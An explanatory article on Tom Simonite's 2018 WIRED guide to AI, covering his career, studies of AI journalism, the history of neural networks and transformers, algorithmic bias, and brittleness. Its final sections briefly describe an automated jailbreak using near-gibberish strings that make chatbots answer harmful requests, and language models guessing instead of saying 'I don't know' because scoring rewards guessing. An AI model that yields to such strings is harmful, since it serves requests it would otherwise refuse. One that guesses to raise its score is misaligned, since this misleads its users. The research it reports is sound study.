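# Tom Simonite's WIRED Guide to Artificial Intelligence

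## The guide, its author and AI journalism in 2018

The *WIRED Guide to Artificial Intelligence* is an explainer that the journalist Tom Simonite wrote around 2018 for WIRED, an American technology magazine. It is part of the WIRED Guides, a series that introduces much-discussed technologies to general readers. The guide covers the history of artificial intelligence (AI) and of deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of their connections.

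Simonite also stressed the technology's flaws and the hype around it, meaning claims that went beyond the evidence. He wrote about algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse or unfair results for some groups of people, and brittleness, a system's tendency to fail on inputs or situations slightly different from those in its training.

This account of the guide is based on trade-press reports about WIRED, notices of Simonite's career and research into AI journalism. It does not draw on the guide's text, so it cannot describe Simonite's wording or how much space he gave each point.

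The guide series came out of WIRED's decision to put up a paywall in early 2018. On February 1, Chris Roush (2018) reported in *Wired launching new sections, including long form, behind paywall* that the magazine was starting three new programs along with the paywall. WIRED's editor, Nicholas Thompson, later described them as long-form reporting, opinion essays and guides to technology issues and products, according to MediaPost's *'Wired' Editor Reflects On Paywall's Status*. An earlier MediaPost report, *'Wired' Launches Paywall, Gears Up For Long-Form Journalism*, gave cryptocurrency and AI as examples of topics for the guides.

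Roush wrote that the new sections would be for subscribers only, but MediaPost reported that non-subscribers would be able to read them too. MediaPost's version seems more likely, since WIRED let non-subscribers read four stories a month, and a guide could presumably be one of the four.

Matt Burgess's similarly named book, *Artificial Intelligence: How Machine Learning Will Shape the Next Decade* (2021), is a separate work. Random House Business published it in a series also called "WIRED guides". In 208 pages, Burgess, another WIRED journalist, discussed how AI works, what it had already produced (voice recognition, self-driving cars) and whether machines can become as intelligent as people. He also covered hacking, discrimination against particular groups and misuse by governments. The two works overlap, most clearly on bias, but the book is not evidence of what Simonite wrote three years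 earlier.

### Simonite's career

Simonite earned a degree in natural sciences at Cambridge and a master's in science communication at Imperial College London. He then spent five years writing and editing technology news at New Scientist before becoming San Francisco bureau chief of MIT Technology Review, according to the magazine's staff profile *Tom Simonite*. There he reported on the companies behind the deep learning boom before he wrote the guide. His last articles for the magazine, from May and June 2017, include pieces on Google's attempts to automate the design of AI, on the chipmaker Nvidia and on how AI could keep accelerating after Moore's law, the long run of steady improvement in computer chips.

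Simonite joined WIRED in June 2017 as a senior writer on AI, so the guide came early in his time there. In the same period he tested how Google Photos labelled images, wrote about bots that cheat and disputed Elon Musk's warnings about AI. He later reported on a text generator's disturbing effects on a video game community and on how Google forced out Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher.

Simonite moved to editing business stories in July 2022, as Roush (2022) reported in *Simonite moves to editing role at Wired*. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, credits him with six years of AI reporting for WIRED, but Roush's dates imply about five. As an editor, he launched the magazine's AI newsletter, Fast Forward, and led the reporters who covered Silicon Valley, according to the hiring announcement that Talking Biz News printed when he left.

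That announcement came from The Washington Post, which hired him as its tech companies editor in June 2024 (Roush, 2024, *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor*). A Pulitzer Center page from after August 2025 still listed this as his job, but it is uncertain whether he holds it at the end of 2026. On February 4, 2026, the paper's executive editor told staff that cuts would reach every newsroom department, according to CJR's *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (2026). There is no public information on whether Simonite was affected.

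His other recent work, co-designing the Pulitzer Center's AI Spotlight Series, is closer in spirit to the guide. The series is a set of free courses that teach journalists to cover AI. The reporter Karen Hao is the lead designer, and Gideon Lichfield, who used to edit WIRED, is another co-designer. The original target was to train 1,000 journalists, with priority for the Global South and underrepresented communities. According to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Spotlight Series* toolkit, the courses have trained nearly 3,000 since 2024, in seven languages.

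The introductory course starts with the history of AI, goes on to neural networks and deep learning, and teaches reporters how to resist hype and find the technology's failures. A more advanced course adds techniques for investigating bias. Simonite's explainer covers nearly the same subjects. But several people designed the courses, which also warn against "unnecessary alarmism", so they don't show what Simonite thought in 2018. The resemblance does suggest that working journalists still need roughly the kind of briefing the guide gave the public.

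### How the British press covered AI in 2018

The best-known study of AI journalism from 2018 is Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, a factsheet that Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published that December. *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed 760 articles about AI, drawn from eight months of coverage in six mainstream UK outlets, including WIRED's UK edition. The researchers used both counting and close reading to study what had prompted each article (its "peg", in newsroom language), whom it used as sources and how it portrayed AI.

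Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) reports that nearly 60% of the articles, around 450, were pegged to an industry product, announcement or initiative. The products included smartphones, running shoes, sex robots and brain preservation. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share from academia and six times the share from government, which implies roughly 17% and 5 or 6%. Elon Musk alone appeared in 12% of the articles.

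The Oxford Martin School gives the 33% as a share of articles, while the Reuters Institute's later essay, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives it as a share of the unique sources in the sample. The two shares could differ, since a third of the sources could appear across most of the articles or in only a few. The essay's version is probably right, because the comparisons with academia and government make more sense as counts of sources, and the Reuters Institute ran the study.

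The close reading, unlike the counts, showed that articles presented AI as a competent solution to problems from cancer to coffee delivery. Journalists seldom asked whether it was the best solution or mentioned that experts disagreed about its effects. In a companion analysis, the same team wrote that such coverage built an expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that could together solve almost anything. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy.

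Brennen attributed some of this to money, since news organisations had been cutting their science and technology specialists. In *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*, he advised reporters to ask how a system works, what makes it AI, and which of its abilities exist today and which are still hypothetical. He also wanted them to drop canned quotes from press releases and talk to engineers, social scientists, activists and regulators.

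The study describes ordinary AI coverage in a neighbouring media market at about the time Simonite's guide came out, but its findings are not about the guide. The sample included WIRED's UK edition, while Simonite wrote for the American magazine. The percentages are weak evidence even about the UK edition, because they are totals over six outlets, and a specialist technology magazine could differ a great deal from the other five without changing them much. The count of news pegs is no measure of the guide either, because explainers, unlike news stories, don't need a peg. Still, the guide stressed bias, brittleness and hype, which much daily coverage did not.

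American coverage was probably partly similar. Piper and Pearman (2026) reviewed research from before chatbots arrived, some of it on American newspapers, and report in *The Many Morals of AI* that coverage focused far more on productivity and efficiency than on governance or ethics. A research team in Canada also found a situation very like the British one, according to Nieman Lab.

### What later studies found

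*Disappointment or hype?*, a more recent content analysis of three leading US dailies, offers some evidence against the view that the press is credulous. It reports a generally cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive in articles where only developers or vendors talked about their own tools. This fits Brennen's worry about sources, although articles that quote only a vendor may also be about product launches, which would tend to get positive coverage whoever was quoted.

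Piper and Pearman's own study is much larger. They collected 8,924 English-language articles about AI, and 4,000 about other topics for comparison, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text) to state the moral of each story, reduce it to keywords and rate the article as negative, neutral or positive. Words like *skepticism*, *risk*, *greed* and *bias* were more common in the morals of North American stories, while *progress*, *prosperity* and *cooperation* were more common elsewhere.

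About 33% of North American AI articles were negative, against 13 to 15% in the other regions. This probably doesn't mean that North American journalists worry more about AI, because about 41% of the North American articles on other subjects were negative too. Piper and Pearman also found that North American AI articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points after they adjusted for sentiment.

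That second result is weaker than it looks. A story with a cautionary moral will nearly always read as negative, and the same models rated both moral and tone, so the adjustment may remove some of what it is meant to isolate. The comparison with other news doesn't have this problem and is the main evidence for the argument.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines which dangers of AI journalists write about. The researchers gathered 42,853 articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to pick out 16,312 that reported a negative impact. They sorted the impacts by type, and an article could fall under several types.

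| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | job losses, deception in politics | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | abusive, violent or sexual material | 8.3% |
| Existential | human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
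| Environmental | energy and water use, emissions | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias, which belong to the second row, appeared in 13.0% of the articles that reported harm, nearly twice the share for existential risk. Of everything the researchers collected, a little under 3% mentioned existential risk. The model that sorted the impacts put about one in seven into a plainly wrong category when the researchers checked it against their own labels, and they dropped six of their twelve categories because it handled them badly.

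The same three researchers got better results with a different set of categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), where the model agreed closely with human labels. This study covered 12,385 articles describing negative impacts, drawn from six countries. It is not independent confirmation, because it covers the same period as the earlier study and the data overlap. Its category for failures and limitations of AI systems is about as close as these studies come to brittleness, though it also includes fears about dangerous capabilities. In the United States, 20.0% of the articles fell into that category, and 20.2% dealt with discrimination and toxic content. The largest American category, at 37.3%, was socioeconomic and environmental harm.

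Right-leaning US outlets raised discrimination in 36.1% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning outlets, an apparent reversal of the British results from 2018. But the two groups meant different things by discrimination. Right-leaning outlets often complained that chatbots were skewed against conservatives, or that an image generator had drawn America's founding fathers as people of color. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of color and about a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false face-recognition match. By the mid-2020s, both political camps were complaining about "AI bias", unlike in the British sample.

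The old concern about sources also persists. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), a study of Danish business news, recommends including more types of sources, investigating AI's promises in practice, and giving more space to its limitations and to companies that don't use it. Brennen had asked British reporters for much the same in 2018.

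## The history of AI and deep learning up to 2018, and what came next

By 2018, AI research was about sixty years old. The usual landmarks are a research proposal from 1955, a simple learning machine from 1958, a 1969 book about that machine's limits, a training method from 1986, and two results from the 2010s that made neural networks famous. Simonite may have picked other episodes for his guide or judged these differently.

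### The Dartmouth proposal

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) suggested that ten people spend two months at the college in the summer of 1956. It based the project on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

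The proposal now looks very optimistic, though it promised progress rather than a solution. The four proposers wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only humans could then solve. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and small to simulate the brain's higher functions, but thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of the machines.

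"Neuron nets" came third on their list of seven topics. Marvin Minsky, one of the four, had already built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. The proposers thought the subject needed more theory.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) is about how a brain stores what it has learned. Rosenblatt worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with money from the US Navy. One theory was that memory holds coded images, which the brain compares with whatever it sees next. Rosenblatt preferred the rival theory, in which experience strengthens some connections, so that a familiar sight sets off the right response without the brain searching stored images. Neural networks still store what they learn in their connections.

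In a perceptron, light falls on a grid of sensory points. These connect, mostly at random, to a layer of "association units", which connect to response units. A unit adds up its excitatory signals, subtracts its inhibitory ones, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The first response to an image is random, but the association units active during that response gain strength, which makes the same response more likely when the image appears again.

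### Why one unit cannot compute "exclusive or"

"Exclusive or" is a function of two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. The answer is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches the threshold θ. To get all four cases right, it has to satisfy four inequalities:

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
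|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. The top row makes θ positive, so 2θ is greater than θ, and so is w₁ + w₂. But the bottom row requires w₁ + w₂ to be less than θ. No weights and threshold can meet all four conditions, so training can't find them.

Adding one hidden unit solves the problem. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a network with a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output. Each input feeds the hidden unit with a weight of 1, and the hidden unit's threshold is 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. Each input also feeds the output unit directly with a weight of 1, and the hidden unit feeds it with a weight of −2. The output unit's threshold is 0.5. If one input is on, the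 output unit receives 1 and fires. If both are on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off, as it does when neither is on.

Rosenblatt's perceptron had units in the middle too, but training did not change the connections leading into them. The perceptron therefore could not learn to make a unit that detected "both inputs on", and would have one only by chance or if someone designed it in.

Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). According to Rumelhart and colleagues, it showed that networks without hidden units fail on many interesting problems. One is parity, or telling whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. With two inputs, this is "exclusive or". Changing any single input flips the right answer, but these networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

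Minsky and Papert pointed out in *Perceptrons* that a network with enough hidden units and the right connections can produce any output for any input, though people often remember the book as a proof that neural networks were a dead end. The difficulty was finding those connections. Researchers had a learning rule that was sure to succeed on any problem a network without hidden units could solve, but they had nothing as powerful for networks with hidden units.

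### How a network learns

Backpropagation filled that gap. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented it in their long chapter and in a short Nature paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). David Parker and Yann LeCun independently found variants of it. In *Deep learning* (2021), Egger, Pepe and colleagues describe essentially the same steps for training modern networks.

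The simplest case is a single unit. Suppose its two inputs are 1 and 0, its weights are 0.4 and −0.2, and the right answer is 1.

1. The unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs: 1 × 0.4 + 0 × (−0.2) = 0.4. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, which does the job of a threshold.
2. An S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the sum into an output between 0 and 1. Here the output is about 0.599.
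3. The error is half the squared difference between the right answer and the output: ½ × (1 − 0.599)², or about 0.08.
4. Calculus then shows how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. This slope is (output − right answer) × output × (1 − output) × input. It is about −0.096 for the first weight and 0 for the second, whose input was 0. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. If it multiplies the slope by 0.5 (the "learning rate"), the first weight rises from 0.4 to about 0.448 and the second stays where it is.

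The same inputs now give an output of about 0.610, slightly closer to 1. Training repeats this process over many examples, known as the training data, until the error is small enough. The smooth function matters because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has no useful slope. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change its output, so there is no way to tell whether to raise or lower the weight.

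This is enough for an output unit, but the training examples don't include a right answer for a hidden one. Backpropagation calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. It multiplies each output unit's error signal by the weight of the connection from the hidden unit, then adds up the results. The hidden unit's error signal is this sum multiplied by its own output × (1 − output). In symbols, δⱼ = yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) Σₖ δₖwₖⱼ, where y is a unit's output, δ its error signal and wₖⱼ the weight from hidden unit j to unit k. The program repeats this one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input. The backward pass takes about as much calculation as the forward one, so the method is practical even for large networks.

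In one run on "exclusive or", a network with a single hidden unit found a solution after 558 passes through the four cases. The solution was roughly a mirror image of the hand-made one, since its hidden unit came on when neither input was on. The method can fail because a program that always moves downhill can get stuck in a shallow dip, or "local minimum". That happened only twice in the hundreds of times Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on this problem.

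A more interesting test in the Nature paper used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. The trees contained 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts were. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of them, and it got the other four right. Some of its hidden units came to represent a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family, although the input gave each person a separate unit and contained no such labels. Four test cases are very few, but the hidden units are good evidence that the network found some of the structure itself.

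### ImageNet and the return of neural networks

The method disappointed its supporters in the 1980s, mainly because networks with many layers were very hard to train. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton say that those networks needed far more labelled data and computing power, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue. Meanwhile, most computer vision researchers thought that people had to design vision systems by hand. A leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

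ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. Its creators paid people online to label the images. An annual competition used about 1,000 of the categories, with 1.2 million images for training. The usual measure was the top-5 error rate, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. In 2012 the neural network that Krizhevsky and the others entered had a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

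The data mattered because the network had 60 million adjustable numbers, mostly weights. A network of that size can fit a small set of examples almost perfectly but do badly on new images, which is called overfitting. Earlier collections of labelled images typically held tens of thousands. Even 1.2 million was too few, so Krizhevsky and colleagues cropped and mirrored the images to make 2,048 times as many examples, most of them near-duplicates. They wrote that they would otherwise have had to use a much smaller network.

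Graphics chips made it practical to train on this much data. They do many simple calculations at once, which suits a program that consists mostly of multiplying and adding. The network was too big for one graphics card, so the researchers split it across two, each with 3 gigabytes of memory, and trained it in five to six days.

The network's design also mattered. It was convolutional, meaning it slid small filters across the image and used the same weights at every position, so it had far fewer weights to learn. The researchers also replaced the S-shaped function with a simpler one that outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. In a test on a smaller network, this made training six times faster. Still, they expected faster chips and bigger datasets alone to improve their results. The Dartmouth proposers, by contrast, had thought machine capacity was the lesser problem.

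### AlphaGo

The board game Go has too many possible continuations for a computer to search them all, and it is hard to tell from a position who is winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program that used one kind of neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. Its developers worked mainly at DeepMind, an AI company that Google owned.

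They first trained a network to predict human players' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The program then played against versions of itself, and training adjusted its weights so that it won more often. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards (here, wins) instead of from examples labeled with the right answer. During a game, AlphaGo combined its networks with a search through possible continuations, a technique that older game-playing programs used. It won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0.

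In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul, according to the news report *Google computer wins final game against S. Korean Go master* (2016). Google wrote that tens of millions of people in China watched the games live. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself.

AlphaGo's victory surprised experts, who had thought such a program was at least a decade away. But Go suits AlphaGo's method unusually well, because the rules never change, a program can play as many games as its computers allow, and every game has a clear result. The victory was therefore much weaker evidence that the method would work on tasks without these advantages.

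### The transformer and large language models

In June 2017, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper about machine translation. The design would matter more than AlphaGo, which was the obvious recent landmark in 2018.

The best translation programs of the time mostly used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time while keeping a running summary. Each step depends on the one before, so these networks make poor use of chips that can do many calculations at once. Information about an early word can also be lost over the many steps before a much later one. Some programs eased this second problem with attention, a way to draw directly on any word in the sentence. The transformer also used attention, but without recurrence.

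Attention starts by computing three lists of numbers for each word (or piece of a word): a query, a key and a value. To update a word, the network compares its query with the key of every word in the sentence. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives a relevance score. It then divides the scores by the square root of the lists' length, to keep them from growing too large for training to work well, and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The word's new representation is the average of all the values, using these weights. The whole calculation fits in one line:

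Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all the words, and dₖ is the length of a query or key. Softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Backpropagation trains the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values, along with the rest of the network.

Each layer of the standard transformer ran eight such calculations, or "heads", in parallel. Two heads in one trained model seemed to help determine what the word "its" referred to. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the researchers added a signal for each word's position. The design's main drawback is that it compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

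On a standard English-to-German test, the larger transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. That was 2 points better than the best earlier system, a combination of several models. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics chips and used about 30% as much computation as that earlier system.

The step from there to a large language model is fairly short. The translation program had an encoder, which read the original sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation by repeatedly predicting the next word. A decoder trained without a sentence to translate can learn to continue any text. This training needs no human labels, because the next word in the document is the right answer. ImageNet had depended on people labelling images, but developers could now use almost any text they could collect. They could also use far more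 computing power, because a transformer can learn to predict every word of a passage at once, with the later words masked from each prediction.

OpenAI published GPT, a transformer decoder, in June 2018. Google followed in October with BERT, which used the transformer's encoder to analyse text. OpenAI then trained much larger versions of GPT, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which it had also trained on human feedback.

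### Why the transformer was easy to miss in 2018

A journalist writing a history in 2018 could not easily have picked out the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues presented it as an advance in translation, and the only other task they tried was parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure. They planned to extend it to images, audio and video, but they did not mention chatbots or a general-purpose text generator. It was also one of several recent attempts to get away from recurrence, and some of the others used convolutional networks. The journalist would have had to guess which would succeed, because no public contest like the match in Seoul had drawn attention to one of them. GPT and BERT, the first strong signs of where the design could lead, came out only during 2018.

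Specialists could see some signs of the transformer's promise. Larger transformers translated better than smaller ones, training took little compute for the quality, and the transformer parser beat all but one of the earlier systems with hardly any tuning. Someone who remembered how data and chips had improved image recognition might have expected the transformer to succeed. But it was only a year old in the middle of 2018, and backpropagation had taken 26 years to get from the Nature paper to the ImageNet result.

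## Bias and brittleness

A neural network gets its behaviour from its training data and the measure of error that training reduces. Flaws in either end up in the results, so algorithmic bias can arise without anyone intending it.

### How bias enters a trained system

Suppose 95% of the faces in a training set belong to one group and 5% to another, and the finished system is right for 99% of the first group and 90% of the second. If the test photos come in the same proportions, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 98.6%. Developers can see the gap only if they score the groups separately. Those who look only at the total also have little reason to close it, since even a perfect score on the smaller group would add just half a percentage point.

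A very large collection can still be skewed, because material from the web reflects whatever is common there. The Markup (2020) typed "Black girls" into a Google tool that suggests search terms to advertisers and got 435 suggestions, 203 of which Google's filter flagged as adult. "White girls" returned no suggestions. The head of a marketing firm thought that pornography companies had produced more pages that Google could connect with the phrase "Black girls". That may explain the adult suggestions, but it doesn't explain why "White girls" returned none, and Google didn't explain this either.

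Bias can also enter through labels, because people write them and their prejudices or mistakes become the "right answers" in training. The choice of goal matters too. A standard error measure treats all wrong labels alike, so labelling a person as an animal counts the same as confusing two breeds of dog. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril lists unbalanced data, prejudiced labelling and a goal that ignores fairness as possible causes of the errors in those companies' products. Outsiders can't tell which of these caused the errors without an independent audit.

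### Simonite's test of Google Photos

In 2015 Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show, labelled photos of the Black software engineer Jacky Alciné and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and promised longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. It said its training data contained too few photos of Black people, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*.

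Simonite tested the repair for WIRED in January 2018, using 40,000 photos. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, while "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked, according to Đuđić Kalinin's *There, I fixed it*. Gizmodo reported that pictures of the animals from the failed searches turned up only under related words such as "zoo" or "jungle". Google confirmed to WIRED that it had blocked "gorilla" after the 2015 incident and was also blocking the other three words.

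Simonite also searched for people. "Black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photos of people of the right gender, whatever their skin colour, and "African American" returned only a grazing antelope. "Afro" and "African" did return pictures of Black people, according to Trusted Reviews' *Google’s fix for its ‘racist’ Photos app couldn’t be clunkier*.

Blocking a label doesn't fix the network, because its weights stay the same. The network still computes a score for every label on each photo, and the app hides the blocked ones. If the network confuses dark-skinned people with apes, it will continue to do so, and the label with the next-highest score may be just as insulting. The block also hides evidence of these errors, so, as Gizmodo pointed out, nobody outside Google could tell whether the software had got any better at distinguishing people from animals.

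Google's image software made similar mistakes later. Kayser-Bril's organisation, AlgorithmWatch, found in 2020 that Google Vision labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun". When the testers lightened the hand, the label changed to "tool". Google responded by showing the "gun" label only when its confidence was very high. In a later test with cartoon characters, darkening the skin usually changed the label from human to animal. Google Vision is a separate product from Photos, so these tests suggest but don't prove a shared cause.

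The New York Times repeated the Photos test in May 2023 with 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, PetaPixel reported. It also didn't find baboons or orangutans, which it had found in 2018, so the block seems to have grown. Apple's photo app had the same gap. It returned a result for "gorilla" only where the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

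Google told the newspaper that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". This is easy to defend as a product decision, since few people need to search for apes and another such insult would be serious. But it also suggests that after eight years Google still did not trust its software to avoid the mistake.

Google Photos still blocks some search terms, though not always for this reason. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user whose searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" failed while "hemp" brought up the same kind of photo, so the software could evidently recognise the plant.

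### Bias in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition has better measurements because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests programs from many developers. Price (2019) summarised an early round in which programs searching 1.6 million FBI mugshots produced more false matches for African American women. A false match can lead to a false accusation. The fairest programs were also among the most accurate, so developers did not have to trade accuracy for fairness.

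NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tracks how error rates vary by age, sex and race. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps were still there in the September 2026 results. Those results concern one-to-one matching, where a program decides whether two photos show the same person.

British police use the riskier kind of search, which compares one photo with a whole database. They run about 25,000 searches a month against roughly 19 million photos of people in custody. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had the National Physical Laboratory test the algorithm. At the setting police use, it returned a match in over 99% of searches when the right person was in the database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The test also found that in some circumstances the algorithm wrongly included people from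 certain groups in its results more often.

At a lower setting, the false positive rate (the share of searches for someone not in the database that still return a match) was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women, Eastern Eye reported. At those rates, 10,000 such searches would return about 4 false matches for white people and 550 for Black people.

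The setting matters because the algorithm scores how similar two faces are and returns matches that score above a threshold. A lower threshold produces more true matches and more false ones. If the algorithm is worse at telling the faces of one group apart, two strangers from that group get higher similarity scores, and the same threshold produces more false matches for that group.

Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* adds that the technology's bias had been known for over a year before the Home Office admitted it. Police forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and they were allowed to use the biased one, so the technology's users, rather than its engineers, chose its goal.

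The Home Office says that trained staff check every match and that no decision is based on the algorithm alone. This lowers the risk of a wrongful investigation, though the false matches staff review will still be disproportionately of Black and Asian people. The ministry has also bought a new algorithm that showed no significant variation between groups in independent tests at suitable settings. This failure has shrunk in the best systems but persists in many others, including some that police have relied on.

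Bias in language models has become harder to see. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that developers had trained to avoid prejudiced statements. The models did well when asked about prejudice directly, but they showed stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health when they had to match names with words or choose which of two people should get which role. The models included GPT-4, which is now far out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how biased the models of late 2026 are, but better evidence that asking a model about its prejudices is a poor test.

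### Good test scores and adversarial examples

Test scores can also mislead more generally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays that instead learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. If one hospital has more pneumonia patients than another, this shortcut lowers the error in training. It also works on test images from the same hospitals, but fails at a new one. An ordinary test can't reveal this brittleness because it shares the quirks of the training data.

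The extreme case is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make a system fail. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photo that a network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence and changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The new photo looks the same to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

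The method turns training around. Backpropagation can calculate how the error depends on each *pixel* as well as on each weight, and the attacker then moves every pixel a tiny step in the direction that makes the error larger:

altered image = image + ε × sign(slope of the error for each pixel)

Here ε is the size of the step, and "sign" keeps only the direction, up or down.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. For example, a unit might add up 150,000 inputs, roughly the number in a small colour image, with weights that average 0.01 in size. If every input moves by 0.007 in the worst direction, the sum moves by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5, which could easily change the answer. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

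The panda is a single picture, but Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a network that read handwritten digits. Using visible changes, larger than those made to the panda, they caused it to misread 89.4% of the altered digits. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%. When they included altered digits in the training, the error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9%, still far above the network's roughly 1% error on normal digits.

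Language models have a similar weakness. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated search for strings of near-gibberish that made chatbots answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Strings found with freely available models often worked on commercial ones too.

### Wrong answers instead of "I don't know"

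The panda network had to choose one of its labels because it could not decline. A language model can write "I don't know", but it often gives a wrong answer instead. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed, out of those it did not answer correctly.

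OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions at maximum effort, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The 59% rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and guesses on 59% of the other 40 gives about 24 wrong answers. A model that gets only 20 right and guesses on 30% of the other 80 also gives 24. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, and a user also needs to know how often it doesn't know.

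Still, the spread from 4% to 59% is too wide for guessing to be a fixed property of the technology. A strong model also doesn't have to guess a lot, since Gemini 4 Carbon led the firm's overall ranking when it scored 11%. Part of the cause may be how developers score answers. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one is penalized no more than a blank, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

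### Specification gaming

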